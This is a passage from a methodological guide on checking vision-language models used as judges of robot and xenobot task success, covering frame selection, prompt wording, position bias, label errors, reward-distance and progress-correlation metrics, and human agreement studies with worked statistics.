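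In at least two of the errors they describe, the judge did have the evidence. In one, the gripper failed to close on some grapes. The grapes looked held from one camera, but two other views clearly showed them still on the table. Gemma-4-31B-it received all three views and answered "success". In another, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl was empty in every later frame. Gemma nevertheless wrote in its reasoning that the apple was clearly visible inside.

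The same model often passed an attempt even when its reasoning included the doubt on which the verdict depended. For a toy left at the mouth of a drawer, the reasoning included the question of whether the toy was in the drawer or only at it, but no answer. Navasardyan and colleagues describe this as a systematic lean towards success when the evidence is unclear. Their claim rests on only an informal reading of one model's reasoning, and two of the specialised detectors lean strongly towards failure. It is still a good reason to check the direction of a judge's errors as well as their number.

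Longer reasoning did not prevent these errors. Gemma averaged 1,868 characters of reasoning for its wrong answers and 1,464 for its right ones. Hard attempts probably produce both longer reasoning and more mistakes, so this difference doesn't show that more reasoning is useless. Running Gemma on the same attempts at two reasoning settings would separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of difficulty.

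### Frames, views and crops

Many judges receive a few frames instead of a video. If an event lasts d seconds and the frames are Δ seconds apart, with Δ longer than d, the chance that a frame shows the event is d/Δ. With 32 frames spread evenly over a minute, there is about a 27 per cent chance that a frame shows a lid knocking against a bowl for half a second. One clear frame taken after the event is enough to show a lasting result, such as a cup on the floor.

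WorldGym, a method for testing controllers without a robot, shows how the choice of frames can affect a judge's accuracy. A model trained on robot videos generates what the camera would show after each action, the controller acts on these generated frames, and a judge decides whether the task succeeded. Objects in a generated video have no true positions, so the evaluator can't compute an engineered metric directly. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, the first version of the method, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) used GPT-4o as the judge and initially sent it only the first and last frames. On recordings from LIBERO, a robot simulator that supplies the true outcome, its accuracy ranged from 0.59 to 0.83 across groups of tasks and was 0.71 for tasks about picking out objects. When they sent frames from the whole video, the judge recognised 95 per cent of the successes in that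 group and passed very few failures. Quevedo and colleagues attribute the improvement to the extra frames, but they also call the earlier prompt suboptimal, so a change in wording may have contributed.

A judge described as seeing the "whole video" may also see only a few frames. In the code that WorldGym's developers later released, the judge gets frames 0, 20 and 40 of an attempt. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reports a check of this selection on 48 recordings of real robots that people had labelled, 24 successes and 24 failures. The judge was Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than those in FailBench. It made six errors, all of them failures that it judged to be successes. With so few recordings, the true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 45 per cent. The failures may not have been visible in the three frames, or the judge may have misread them.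 Someone could probably find out in a few minutes by looking at the 18 frames from those six recordings.

The judge can also fail to make out the deciding detail even when the frame contains it. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) showed models two frames from simulated kitchen tasks and asked which was closer to the goal. Gemini 3 was right 54.7 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Methods designed to estimate progress averaged 73 per cent on frames more than seven seconds apart, but 56 per cent on frames one to five seconds apart.

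The researchers then fine-tuned a small model on successes and failures of the same controller from matching starts. It reached 93.6 per cent and lost only two points on the closely spaced frames. The other models had received the same kind of frames, so most of the information must have been there and they were failing to use it. Without failures in the training data, the fine-tuned model's accuracy dropped by 26 per cent on pairs of one success and one failure. These findings are compatible with the poor results of the specialised detectors in FailBench, because Sudhakar and colleagues tested their model mainly on the tasks and controllers it was trained for, while most of the FailBench collections were unfamiliar to the detectors.

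Navasardyan and colleagues tried to help the judge by cropping its video. A model was given four frames and the instruction, but not the outcome, and drew one rectangle around the region needed to determine the outcome. The judge then received the cropped video with everything else unchanged, though footage from moving cameras, such as those on the robot's wrist, was left uncropped. When Gemini 3 Flash both chose the crops and judged the videos, mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong. The net gain of 63 is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0015) but is modest given that 383 verdicts changed. About half of it came from a single simulated collection, and Gemma's score on that collection did not change when it judged the same crops.

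Blacking out everything outside the rectangle worked almost as well as cropping, while enlarging the crop to full size removed most of the gain. The benefit therefore seems to come from removing distractions, not from showing detail at a larger size. The score fell on three of the collections. One of these has many attempts where the robot moved the wrong object or put the right one in the wrong place, and a tight crop may cut out what reveals such a mistake. A crop is safe only if every fact on the list is still visible in it.

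### Instructions that change the intended outcome

A prompt can also tell the judge to ignore part of the intended outcome. Quevedo and colleagues told their judge that the video was low-resolution and that it should disregard specific object identities when necessary. If the task was to pick up a certain object and place it in the basket, any object in the basket would count as a success. They did this because the frames measured 256 by 256 pixels and the video model sometimes made an object vanish or turn into another.

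But this changes what the score measures. Suppose a controller ignores the noun in its instruction and always puts the nearest of five objects in the basket. If the named object is the nearest one in a fifth of the attempts, the true success rate is 20 per cent, but a judge that follows the prompt will report 100 per cent. The score is then a fair measure of how often the robot gets something into the basket, but it doesn't measure whether the controller responds to the object's name, which is a large part of what language-conditioned control is supposed to do.

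The judge's low false-positive rate doesn't rule out this problem, because the rate would reflect it only if the failed attempts included wrong objects. Many failures, such as dropping whatever the gripper picks up, still count as failures under the relaxed rule. The checks also used real and simulator recordings, whereas the judge's job is to score generated ones. In one test, Quevedo and colleagues added noise to a controller's movements until it succeeded only 9 per cent of the time in the simulator. The success rate estimated using the video model and judge was 50 per cent. The researchers attribute the overestimate to the video model generating false successes. A lenient judge could also have contributed, but the combined figure doesn't separate the two effects.

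If the frames are too coarse to identify objects, a better prompt would ask separately whether any object ended up in the basket and whether it was the named one, and would allow "cannot tell" as an answer to the second question. The evaluator could then report the first result separately, labeled as whether any object ended up in the basket.

### One verdict or several

Separate questions are also useful for tasks with several steps. *Score the Steps, Not Just the Goal* (ElMallah, Chhajer and Lee, 2025) describes a robot that picks up spatulas, flips a pancake and puts it on a plate. The robot completed the first two steps every time but the whole task only 17 per cent of the time. A single success rate would not show that only the last step needs work.

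ElMallah and colleagues propose StepEval, in which the judge returns a zero or one for each step. The judge can score all the steps in one query, or score each step in a separate query with frames chosen to show it. Separate queries allow a close view of each step, but sending the full set of images every time multiplies the number of images processed by the number of steps. StepEval is a blueprint, so it offers no evidence yet about which form is more accurate. ElMallah and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's accuracy step by step wherever true labels exist, because errors can carry over from one step to the next. For example, a judge that misses a failed grasp may also report a lift that never happened.

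Combining the answers into one verdict changes the balance of errors. Suppose a task has five steps, an attempt counts as a success only if all five pass, and the judge is right about each step 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A fully successful attempt then passes with probability 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent. An attempt that failed at one step passes with probability 0.05 × 0.95⁴, or 4 per cent. Having fewer false positives but more false negatives may suit a judge that filters training data, but it will make a good controller's reported success rate too low.

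A robot can complete every step and then knock the cup over, so completing the steps doesn't guarantee the intended outcome. Unless that outcome includes how the task is done, the final verdict should come from questions about the end state, with the steps used for diagnosis. The evaluator also has to decide beforehand how to count "cannot tell" answers. Counting them as failures is the cautious choice when the verdict is used as a reward, but anyone publishing a success rate should report those attempts separately.

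### Which image comes first

When a judge compares two images, its answer can depend on their order. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, used small models to compare images of simulated robots and turned the answers into extra reward during training. To test the answers, they asked about every combination of 100 images in both orders for each of seven tasks, or 10,000 questions per task.

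| Task | Judge | Preferred first | Preferred second | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | Ovis2 | 1,906 | 8,094 | 0.594 |
| Open a window | Ovis2 | 639 | 9,361 | 0.547 |
| Open a drawer | Ovis2 | 567 | 9,335 | 0.477 |
| Open a door | Ovis2 | 1,117 | 8,857 | 0.485 |
| Open a microwave | Qwen3-VL | 5,436 | 3,951 | 0.753 |
| Turn on a burner | Qwen3-VL | 5,356 | 4,081 | 0.702 |
| Turn on a light | Qwen3-VL | 3,703 | 5,590 | 0.604 |

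The accuracy excludes the remaining answers, which gave no preference. Always choosing the same position would score 0.495. Ovis2 chose the second image at least 80 per cent of the time, while Qwen3-VL favoured one position less strongly, and not always the same one. The two models were used in different simulators with different prompts, so the table can't show that Qwen3-VL would be less biased elsewhere.

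The numbers also show how much of Ovis2's output was a real preference. A judge that prefers one image of a pair will choose it in both orders, which means answering "first" once and "second" once. For the window, Ovis2 answered "first" only 639 times, so it can have kept to the same image in at most 639 of the 4,950 pairs, or 13 per cent. In the rest it contradicted itself, and each contradiction produced one right answer and one wrong one. If C is the number of consistent pairs and R the number of those in which it chose correctly, its roughly 5,470 right answers give

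(4,950 − C) + 2R = 5,470

Since C is at most 639, at least 90% of the consistent answers were correct (R/C ≥ 0.9). Asking in both orders and discarding contradictory answers would therefore have made a judge that was only slightly better than guessing usually right, though it would rarely have answered. For the drawer, however, the same calculation shows that at most 40% of the consistent answers were correct. Swapping the order exposes position bias, but it doesn't catch a judge that consistently picks the wrong image.

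Order matters in training too. Sudhakar and colleagues describe training pairs in which the better frame always comes second, so the model can learn to answer "second" without using either image. Anyone who copies this method should swap half of the pairs at random and change the labels to match.

### A checklist for the judge's input and prompt

1. List the facts that decide success, and next to each one the frame or view that shows it.
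2. Stage one failure for each fact and check that a person can see the difference in the judge's own input.
3. Include the start if the instruction asks for a change, and frames from after the robot has let go.
4. Space the frames more closely than the shortest event that matters, and keep every listed fact inside any crop.
5. Ask about each fact or step separately if the reason for a failure matters, and allow "cannot tell".
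6. Remove any instruction to overlook part of the task, or rename the reported outcome to match.
7. Ask about pairs of images in both orders.
8. Save the exact prompt, frame numbers, image size and model version with every score.

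## Comparing the score with a measured outcome

Once the judge's input and prompt are fixed, an evaluator can compare its scores with outcomes measured another way. An evaluator who sees the scores before choosing a metric or cutoff may unintentionally choose the one that agrees with them best.

1. Write down the intended outcome before looking at any scores.
2. Choose an engineered metric that the judge never sees.
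3. Test how reliable the metric itself is.
4. Fix the rule that turns the metric into a measured label, such as "the cup's centre is within 3 cm of the plate's centre five seconds after release".
5. Compute the AUC separately for each behaviour that the instructions ask for.
6. Inspect every large disagreement between the scores and the labels.

Mean pairwise distance in *ZapGPT* met the second condition but would have failed the third for scattering.

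In *Toward Controlling Biology with Language*, Le and colleagues took most of these steps with xenobots, small swimming constructs made of frog cells. They used an existing archive instead of running a new experiment. Each bot in the archive had received one electrical pulse, lasting between 1 and 327 seconds, and a camera had photographed the dish every five seconds. The 221 archive entries yielded 155 usable recordings, each showing a different bot, typically for about 40 minutes before the pulse and 40 minutes after it.

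### Testing the metric first

The main metric is the bot's speed, and measuring it requires knowing where the bot is. The bot covers about 0.01 per cent of the picture, among bubbles and debris that look much like it. A general-purpose tracker failed to find it in 23.8 per cent of frames and gave no warning. In the failures they examined, Le and colleagues found that the tracker had marked a thin band across the dish, which passed a test based on pixel count. The recorded position then jumped by about 3,000 pixels, and the tracker went on searching in the wrong place. When it found nothing, it kept the last position, which gives a speed of zero, so bots that the tracker had lost could have been recorded as stopped.

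The researchers therefore tracked every recording with two other methods. One separates moving objects from the still background, and the other looks for dark patches of the right size and shape. The two positions typically differed by less than a fifth of a body length, and the rank correlation between their baseline speeds was 0.97. The researchers also looked at every recording in which the first method had lost the bot, filled the gaps from the second method in six, and dropped five in which they could trust neither. A second method only helps where it fails independently of the first, and both of these start from the same operator click on the first frame, so a click on a bubble could cause both to fail.

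Deciding whether a bot slowed down also requires a baseline speed from before the pulse. Xenobots change speed over tens of minutes even without a pulse, so a long baseline may be out of date, while a short one is noisy. Le and colleagues chose the baseline length using only film from before the pulse, so the pulse's effect could not influence the choice. For each candidate length, they compared two neighbouring windows by intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in speed that comes from lasting differences between bots. The correlation was 0.96 for three-minute windows and 0.85 for ten-minute windows.

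They chose a three-minute baseline using a rule they had written in advance. The same rule gave one minute in about a third of random resamples of the bots, so they repeated the analysis with baselines of one, two and five minutes. Making the pulse 2.7 times as long multiplied the rate of stopping by 2.60 with the three-minute baseline and by between 2.61 and 2.71 with the others.

Repeatable measurements can still be wrong. A tracker stuck on a bubble gives the same speed in every window, so the second tracker matters as well as the correlation. With robots, someone can check the metric more directly by placing the cup at measured positions on and off the plate and seeing whether the metric is right each time.

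The rules that turn speed into a label need similar care. Le and colleagues count a bot as stopped if its average speed falls below 0.1 pixels per second in any three-minute window that begins within ten minutes of the pulse. They count it as faster if its average change over the first 15 minutes is above zero, which leaves no margin for normal drift. Even without a pulse, one bot in ten changes speed by more than a factor of 1.45 between neighbouring windows, so a bot labelled "faster" for a 5 per cent gain may only have drifted. Leaving out bots whose change is within the normal drift would give fewer but more trustworthy labels.

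### What the judge saw and how well it agreed

The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, received plots of each bot's movement instead of film and was not told how long the pulse had lasted. In a fresh session for each image, it described what the bot did before and after the pulse, then scored 176 instructions, such as "Bring the creature to a stop", from 0 to 100. The researchers labelled the images with random codes, shuffled the instructions and saved every response.

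They used two main kinds of plot. The short plot shows speed and path from three minutes before the pulse to 15 minutes after it. The long plot covers everything after the pulse and adds the direction of turning, with arrows along the path. The judge used the short plot to score all the instructions and the long plot to score 90 of them, which covered five behaviours.

| Behaviour | Bots that showed it | AUC, short plot | AUC, long plot | Depends on pulse length? |
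|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 61 of 121 | 0.95 | – | yes |
| Keeps moving | 60 of 121 | 0.96 | – | yes |
| Moves faster | 21 of 121 | 0.95 | – | yes |
| Slows but keeps moving | 37 of 121 | 0.91 | 0.82 | weakly |
| Stops, then moves again | 36 of 81 | 0.75 | 0.85 | weakly at most |
| Starts moving from rest | 10 of 34 | 0.95 | 0.98 | no |
| Keeps its turning direction | 49 of 59 | 0.75 | 0.87 | no |
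| Reverses its turning direction | 10 of 59 | 0.42 | 0.92 | no |

A single AUC for all the instructions would have hidden most of this. It would also have made the judge look better than it is, because the list includes 18 impossible requests, such as "make it photosynthesise", which any judge can score low.

The last row shows most clearly how much the evidence matters. The short plot doesn't show which way the bot was turning, and the judge's AUC for reversals was 0.42. With only ten reversals, the standard error is about 0.1, so this result is compatible with guessing, though Le and colleagues call it below chance. With the long plot, the same judge reached 0.92 on the same bots, a difference far too large to be sampling error.

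Giving the judge more evidence did not always help. For bots that slowed but kept moving, the AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.82 with the long plot. The label covers only the first 15 minutes after the pulse, while the long plot typically runs for about 40 minutes, so the judge's score and the label covered different periods.

The prompt also made low scores ambiguous. It defined 50 as "cannot tell", but also required a low score if the figure could not show the instructed behaviour. A low score could therefore mean either that the bot did not turn round or that the figure could not show whether it did.

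For every behaviour except turning reversal, negated instructions such as "never let it come to rest" gave AUCs within 0.02 of those for positive instructions. For turning reversal, the negated AUC was 0.53 with the short plot and 0.88 with the long one. In a pilot with 20 bots, the scores for "freeze the organism" and "never let it come to rest" had a rank correlation of −0.96, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings.

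This is good evidence that the judge interpreted the negations correctly, but it scored all the instructions for an image in one session. Its scores for different wordings of the same request varied by only about one point, so the 176 instructions amount to about nine separate judgments per bot. The judge could also compare each negated instruction with the plainer ones around it. Scoring each negated instruction in its own session would show whether the judge can interpret it correctly without that comparison.

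Le and colleagues describe the judge and the measurements as two independent instruments, but both rely on the same tracks. If the tracker followed a bubble instead of a bot, the plot and the label would both be wrong, and they would probably agree. The judge never received the labels, but it received the measurements behind them, so the study meets the second condition only in part. An AUC of 0.95 shows that the judge can match a plot of speed to a sentence, but not whether it could recognise a stopped bot on film. The evidence that the tracks are accurate comes from the comparison between the two trackers.

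### When the label is wrong

The judge's score and the label can disagree widely because the judge is wrong, because the label is wrong, or because they measure different things. Le and colleagues found examples of the last two.

In recording 114, the bot paused for about two minutes after the pulse and then swam as fast as before. The recording is labeled as a stop, but the judge described a pause followed by fast swimming and gave "freeze" a score of only 15 to 20. A two-minute pause can make a whole three-minute window count as a stop because the rule averages the logarithm of the speed, which gives very low speeds a lot of weight. For two minutes at 0.01 pixels per second and one minute at 1 pixel per second, the ordinary average is 0.34, but the logarithmic average is about 0.05, which is below the cutoff. Le and colleagues suggest requiring the stop to last.

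In recording 093, the bot zigzagged, reversing its heading almost every ten seconds. Its turning angle was therefore close to 180 degrees, where a tiny change can switch the sign. Turns of +179 and −179 degrees are almost the same movement, but the metric counts them as opposite directions. The label describes a reversal in turning, although the long plot shows only a zigzag.

In a third case, from the pilot, neither side was clearly wrong, because the instruction left open what "before" meant. One bot had rested for most of the time before the pulse, moved just before it, and then stopped. When the plot showed the whole earlier period, the judge gave "freeze" a score of 35, because little had changed. When the plot showed only the last three minutes, the score was 72.

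A few such cases can noticeably change the AUC. One stopped bot that scores below every bot that kept moving lowers the AUC for stopping by 1/61, or about 0.016. The judge's AUC was 0.047 short of perfect, which is about the effect of three such bots. The only way to tell how many of the errors came from the judge and how many from the labels is to inspect them.

The inspection can also introduce bias. Suppose ten of the 121 labels are wrong, and the judge disagrees with six of them and agrees with the other four. An evaluator who reviews only disagreements will correct the six, which raises the AUC, but will miss the four that inflate it. It is safer to mix the disagreements with a random sample of agreements and give them all to someone who sees neither the score nor the label. If the rule is faulty, the evaluator should change it for every recording and report the AUC under both versions.

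### Recognising a behaviour and causing it

Le and colleagues also used the judge's scores to train a controller that chooses a pulse length for an instruction. As in *ZapGPT*, a sentence encoder feeds a neural network, but here the network outputs only two numbers, β₀ and β₁. These define a curve for the probability that a pulse of length d will produce the requested behaviour:

P(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁z)))

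Here z is the logarithm of d, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the bots. The controller picks the pulse length with the highest probability, which is always the shortest or longest available because the curve only rises or only falls.

The researchers trained one version on the judge's scores, divided by 100, and another on the measured labels. They tested both versions on bots and instructions held out of training, using the three behaviours that clearly depend on pulse length. The AUC against the measured labels was 0.758 for the version trained on scores and 0.761 for the one trained on labels. Over five training runs, both versions chose the right end of the range for all 26 held-out instructions, ten of which were negated.

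Le and colleagues conclude that the judge can replace hand-made labels without measurable loss, but the AUCs are weak evidence for this. For any one instruction, the curve ranks bots by pulse length, and the order depends only on the sign of β₁. Two controllers with the same sign therefore rank the bots identically, however much their probabilities differ. Both versions had the correct sign every time, so their AUCs were almost certain to match, and a much noisier judge could have produced AUCs as good.

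The probabilities are a harder test, and the judge's scores and the labels give different ones. When the researchers fitted one curve per behaviour, the chance of stopping after the longest pulse was 0.73 from the scores and 0.83 from the labels. They attribute such gaps to the judge's middling scores for borderline bots. The gap would matter for their proposed planner, which would choose the shortest pulse that reaches a target probability and refuse the request if none does. With a target of 0.8, the planner would find a suitable pulse using the curve fitted to labels but refuse the request using the curve fitted to scores.

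How well the controller handled negation depended heavily on the encoder. The encoder in the main experiment had been trained to recognise whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. With an encoder that lacked this training, the controller chose the right pulse for only five of the ten negated instructions. Fine-tuning the original encoder did not help, and it made the controller choose the wrong end of the range for "don't let it keep swimming".

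The last column of the table concerns the pulse, not the judge. Of the 19 bots that received pulses longer than 220 seconds, 17 stopped within ten minutes, compared with none of the 22 that received pulses of 30 seconds or less. By contrast, about 17 per cent of bots reversed their turning direction regardless of pulse length. The judge recognised those reversals with an AUC of 0.92, but changing the pulse length would not make them more likely. A controller built on this archive should therefore refuse a request to turn the other way.

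The archive has no untreated bots, so it can't be used to show that the pulse made the bots stop. The judge's AUC can still be measured, because it only compares scores with labels. Le and colleagues tried to create a substitute for untreated bots by pretending that a pulse had occurred partway through the earlier film. Tests that should have given false positives 5 per cent of the time gave them at least 21 per cent of the time, because the bots change so much on their own. The researchers abandoned the idea and claim only that behaviour varies with pulse length.

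Nobody has yet applied one of the controller's chosen pulses to a new bot. A single model scored each image once per plot, so the study doesn't measure how much the scores would change on a second try or with another judge.

### Distance from a known reward function

Some simulated tasks come with a reward function that gives the correct value for every state. An evaluator can then compare the judge with the whole function instead of with a set of labels. Rocamonde and colleagues did this for CLIP in 2023 using EPIC distance, which compares two reward functions without training a controller on either. Gleave and colleagues introduced the measure in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020).

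The calculation first puts both rewards into a standard form. This removes shaping, a kind of extra reward for intermediate steps that leaves the best behaviour unchanged. It then takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite rewards. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that rescaling a reward or adding a constant to it does not change the distance. This makes the distance suitable for CLIP, whose raw scores are not calibrated.

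If the true reward is 1 in goal states and 0 elsewhere, ρ is simply the correlation between scores and labels:

ρ = (SD of labels / SD of scores) × (mean score in goal states − mean score in other states)

where SD is the standard deviation. Treating the ten cup attempts from the first section as states gives a ρ of 0.52 and a distance of 0.49. Their AUC was 0.83. The distance depends on the spacing of the scores, while the AUC depends only on their order.

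Rocamonde and colleagues measured the distance between CLIP's scores and human labels for the kneeling humanoid, using four sizes of CLIP. The distance shrank steadily as the models grew, but the success rate of controllers trained on those scores was 0 per cent with each of the three smaller models and 100 per cent with the largest. The distance ranked the models sensibly but did not predict the size at which training would begin to work.

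Gleave and colleagues proved a limit on how much a controller can lose by following a reward at a given EPIC distance from the true one, but *STARC* (2023) sets a stricter standard for such guarantees and proves that no measure of EPIC's type meets it. Rocamonde and colleagues recommended independent monitoring of any controller trained on a model-based judge's scores.

### Scores that rise with time

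Value-order correlation (VOC) needs neither labels nor a known reward. It is the rank correlation between the judge's scores for the frames of a video of an expert doing the task and the order of those frames. It is 1 if every frame scores higher than the one before and −1 if every frame scores lower. This assumes that an expert is always getting closer to the goal, so that time can stand in for progress.

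*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, VOC, together with a judging method called GVL. GVL gives a vision-language model the frames of a video in random order, identifies the video's first frame, and prompts the model to estimate how complete the task is in each. The average VOC was 0.74 on RT-1, a large collection of robot recordings, and −0.01 on another, DROID. On 250 difficult two-armed tasks, the median was 0.12, and it rose to 0.37 when the model was first shown one worked example.

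Ma and colleagues took DROID's low VOC as a sign of poor data, and they did find many recordings with bad camera angles or hidden objects. But they also used VOC to assess the judge, and we can't tell from a low VOC alone whether the problem is the judge or the video.

A high VOC can mislead too. A judge that scores every frame by elapsed time alone, as t/T, has a VOC of 1 on every video, including one in which the robot never touches the cup.

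An accurate judge can even do worse. Suppose a robot lifts a cup, drops it, picks it up again and sets it on the plate, with true progress of 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 in six frames. A judge that reports exactly these values has a VOC of 0.71. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) makes the same objection and also correlates scores with reference values that account for mistakes.

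Models do take this shortcut. When Ma and colleagues gave their model the frames in the original order, its values tended to rise steadily whatever the robot did, and the VOCs of successful and failed attempts were similar. After the frames were shuffled to remove the easiest clue, GVL correctly classified 71 per cent of simulated attempts, using a VOC above 0.5 as the threshold for success. About half the attempts in the set had succeeded.

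Another test plays a successful video forwards and then backwards as one continuous recording. The scores should rise in the first half and fall in the second. In *RoboValue*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) average the correlations for the two halves, counting a fall in the second half as correct, and call the result Cycle-VOC. The t/T judge gets 1 for the first half and −1 for the second, so its Cycle-VOC is 0. The table also gives the AUC of the final scores, with ties counted as errors.

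| Judge | VOC | Cycle-VOC | AUC of final scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Flora | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| TOPReward-32B | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| RoboMeter-4B | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

TOPReward-32B has a higher VOC than Claude Opus 5.5 but is much worse at telling success from failure. If its correlation in the forward half was about the same as its ordinary VOC, its correlation in the backward half must have been about −0.43, which would mean that its scores tended to keep rising while the task was being undone. The model can't have inferred the time from written timestamps, because Liu and colleagues had removed them.

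*A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines the two directions as 2ab/(a + b), where a is the VOC and b is the correlation for reversed order. This works when both are positive. But if a is 1, the result is −18 when b is −0.9, and the formula divides by zero when b is −1. A plain average avoids both problems.

Judges also need testing on real attempts, because some real failures don't look like a reversed video. Liang and colleagues checked whether each change in the score went in the same direction as the change in the task. They included a control that always answers "rising". Their figures imply that this control is right about 90 per cent of the time, because most of the changes were rises. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most accurate of the general-purpose models, was right 86.5 per cent of the time.

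The control scored only about 0.47 on macro-F1, which averages a score for detecting rises and a score for detecting falls, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.63. But about half of the specialised robot judges that used a single camera scored below the control.

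## Running a human agreement study

Many instructions, such as folding a napkin neatly, have no engineered metric, and many robot videos come without data on object positions. In these cases, an evaluator can ask people whether each attempt succeeded and compare the judge's scores with their answers. The usefulness of this comparison depends on choices that are hard to change once rating has begun.

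### Who rates and what they see

The person who ran the robot usually knows most about what happened. RoboArena, a project that tests robot controllers at several sites, relies on that person's judgment. In the procedure Tian and colleagues describe, an evaluator picks a task, runs several controllers on the same robot from similar starting conditions, and scores each attempt from 0 to 100. For one pair of attempts, the evaluator also says which was better and why.

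Raters who work from video are cheaper. In *RobotArena ∞*, Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hired crowdworkers to compare videos of simulated robots, reasoning that ordinary people will be the robots' users. That is a good reason if the question is which robot behaved more acceptably, but a weaker one if success depends on a detail that untrained raters may miss, such as whether a plug is fully in its socket.

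The evaluator also has to decide whether raters see the full scene or only the frames given to the judge. To measure how well the score tracks the outcome, the labels should come from the fullest view available, because a cup hidden behind a plate in the judge's frames will also mislead raters who see only those frames. A separate group can rate the judge's frames if the evaluator wants to know how well the judge interprets them and how many disagreements come from missing evidence.

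The human raters and the judge need the same definition of success. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested judges of software agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by clicking and typing. An agent failed if it gave the right answer without obtaining or checking it on the computer. The raters followed this rule, and the judge's prompt included it. If only the raters had known the rule, a judge that accepted lucky guesses would have looked inaccurate because it was using a different definition of success.

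Raters should not see the judge's score, which could sway them, or know which controller they are watching, since they may expect a new one to do better. RoboArena hides the controllers' identities, and so did Jangir and colleagues. When raters compare two videos, randomising which one appears on the left is also wise, because people may favour one side just as some models favour the second image.

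### Scores or pairs

Raters often find it easier to compare two outcomes than to score one. Two people may agree that one napkin is neater than another and still disagree about whether it deserves 60 or 75. But comparisons can't yield a success rate. An evaluator should collect the same kind of judgment from people that the judge produces, whether success verdicts or preferences.

The wording of the question matters as much as the format. *RobotArena ∞* asked crowdworkers which robot performed better, a question that covers both the outcome and how the robot reached it. If an arm knocks a cup onto the plate by accident, raters might judge it the worse performer but still answer yes to "Is the cup on the plate?"

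Jangir and colleagues also required raters to explain their choices in writing, and found that this made the ratings more accurate. When the judge disagrees with a rater, the explanation shows which detail the rater relied on. Raters should be free to answer "tie" or "cannot tell", since forced guesses add noise to the labels.

### Which attempts to include

A random sample of the attempts the judge will score estimates how often it will agree with human raters in practice. But if only 5 per cent of attempts succeed, a random sample of 200 contains about ten successes, too few to measure how often the judge misses one. Sampling equal numbers of successes and failures solves this, provided the evaluator reports the error rates for each separately. The sample should also cover several controllers, because a judge may handle one controller's typical mistakes well but not another's. Sun and colleagues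 used agents built on four model families for this reason.

Attempts that are easy to judge raise agreement. Before the main comparisons, Jangir and colleagues gave each crowdworker a quiz of ten pairs with clear differences and admitted those who judged at least eight correctly. The quiz screens out people who aren't paying attention, since someone guessing at random would pass only about 5 per cent of the time, but it doesn't measure how well those who pass judge close pairs.

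Agreement between people and a judge on such pairs would be just as uninformative. Suppose a judge picks the better attempt in 98 per cent of clear pairs and 55 per cent of close ones, and that half of all pairs are close. It would agree with perfect raters on 76.5 per cent of a random sample but 98 per cent of a sample of clear pairs. Raters would also agree with one another on the clear pairs, so high agreement between them would not reveal the problem.

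The 8,749 comparisons in the main study included close pairs as well as clear ones. However, raters could call a tie, and the researchers left ties out when they calculated the ranking. That is reasonable for a ranking, but ties are the closest pairs, so anyone who reports an agreement rate without them should also report how many there were.

### How many raters and how many attempts

If a single rater mislabels one attempt in ten, a perfect judge will appear to be wrong 10 per cent of the time. Rating more attempts will make this estimate more precise but won't remove the error. The majority verdict of three such raters is wrong about 3 per cent of the time if they make their mistakes independently.

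Sun and colleagues had three people label every attempt. When the three disagreed, two senior reviewers examined the attempt together and decided on the label. The work took roughly 800 hours for the 1,019 attempts they kept, or about 47 minutes each. Having several people rate perhaps a third of the attempts and one person rate the rest would take fewer hours and still be enough to estimate how often raters disagree.

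The number of attempts determines how precisely a study can measure the judge's errors. In *OSCAR*, Wu and Gao (2026) used generated video to evaluate robot controllers, as in WorldGym, with GPT-5 as the judge. To check the judge, they gave it 32 frames from each of 100 real RoboArena recordings, half of them labelled successes by humans. It matched the human label on 78. Its recall, the share of successes it recognised, was 0.66, and its specificity, the share of failures it recognised, was 0.90. These rates imply that it recognised 33 of the 50 successes and 45 of the 50 failures.

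| | Judge: success | Judge: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: success | 33 | 17 | 50 |
| Human: failure | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

With only 50 failures, the specificity of 0.90 is a rough estimate. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true values for an observed share p in a sample of n:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95 per cent interval, z is 1.96. With p = 0.9 and n = 50, the interval is (0.938 ± 0.092) / 1.077, or about 0.79 to 0.96. The judge might therefore pass anywhere from 4 to 21 per cent of failures. The interval for recall is wider, from 0.52 to 0.78. Measuring a false positive rate of 10 per cent to within three percentage points takes nearly 400 failures, and more if many of them come from the same task, because the judge is likely to repeat its mistakes there.

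Wu and Gao conclude that their judge under-reports success. It did in their sample, where the judge passed 38 attempts and people passed 50. But with the same error rates, it would over-report success for any controller that truly succeeds less than about 23 per cent of the time, because its false positives would outnumber the successes it missed.

It is also unclear how many of the 22 disagreements were misreadings. RoboArena's evaluators watched the robot itself, while the judge had 32 frames. The two may have applied different standards as well. The judge's prompt required full completion, but in one example Wu and Gao discuss, the human evaluator gave credit for partial progress at putting food on a plate. More seriously, Wu and Gao checked the judge on real recordings and then used it on generated ones. Having people label a sample of the generated videos would show whether the error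 rates are similar for them.

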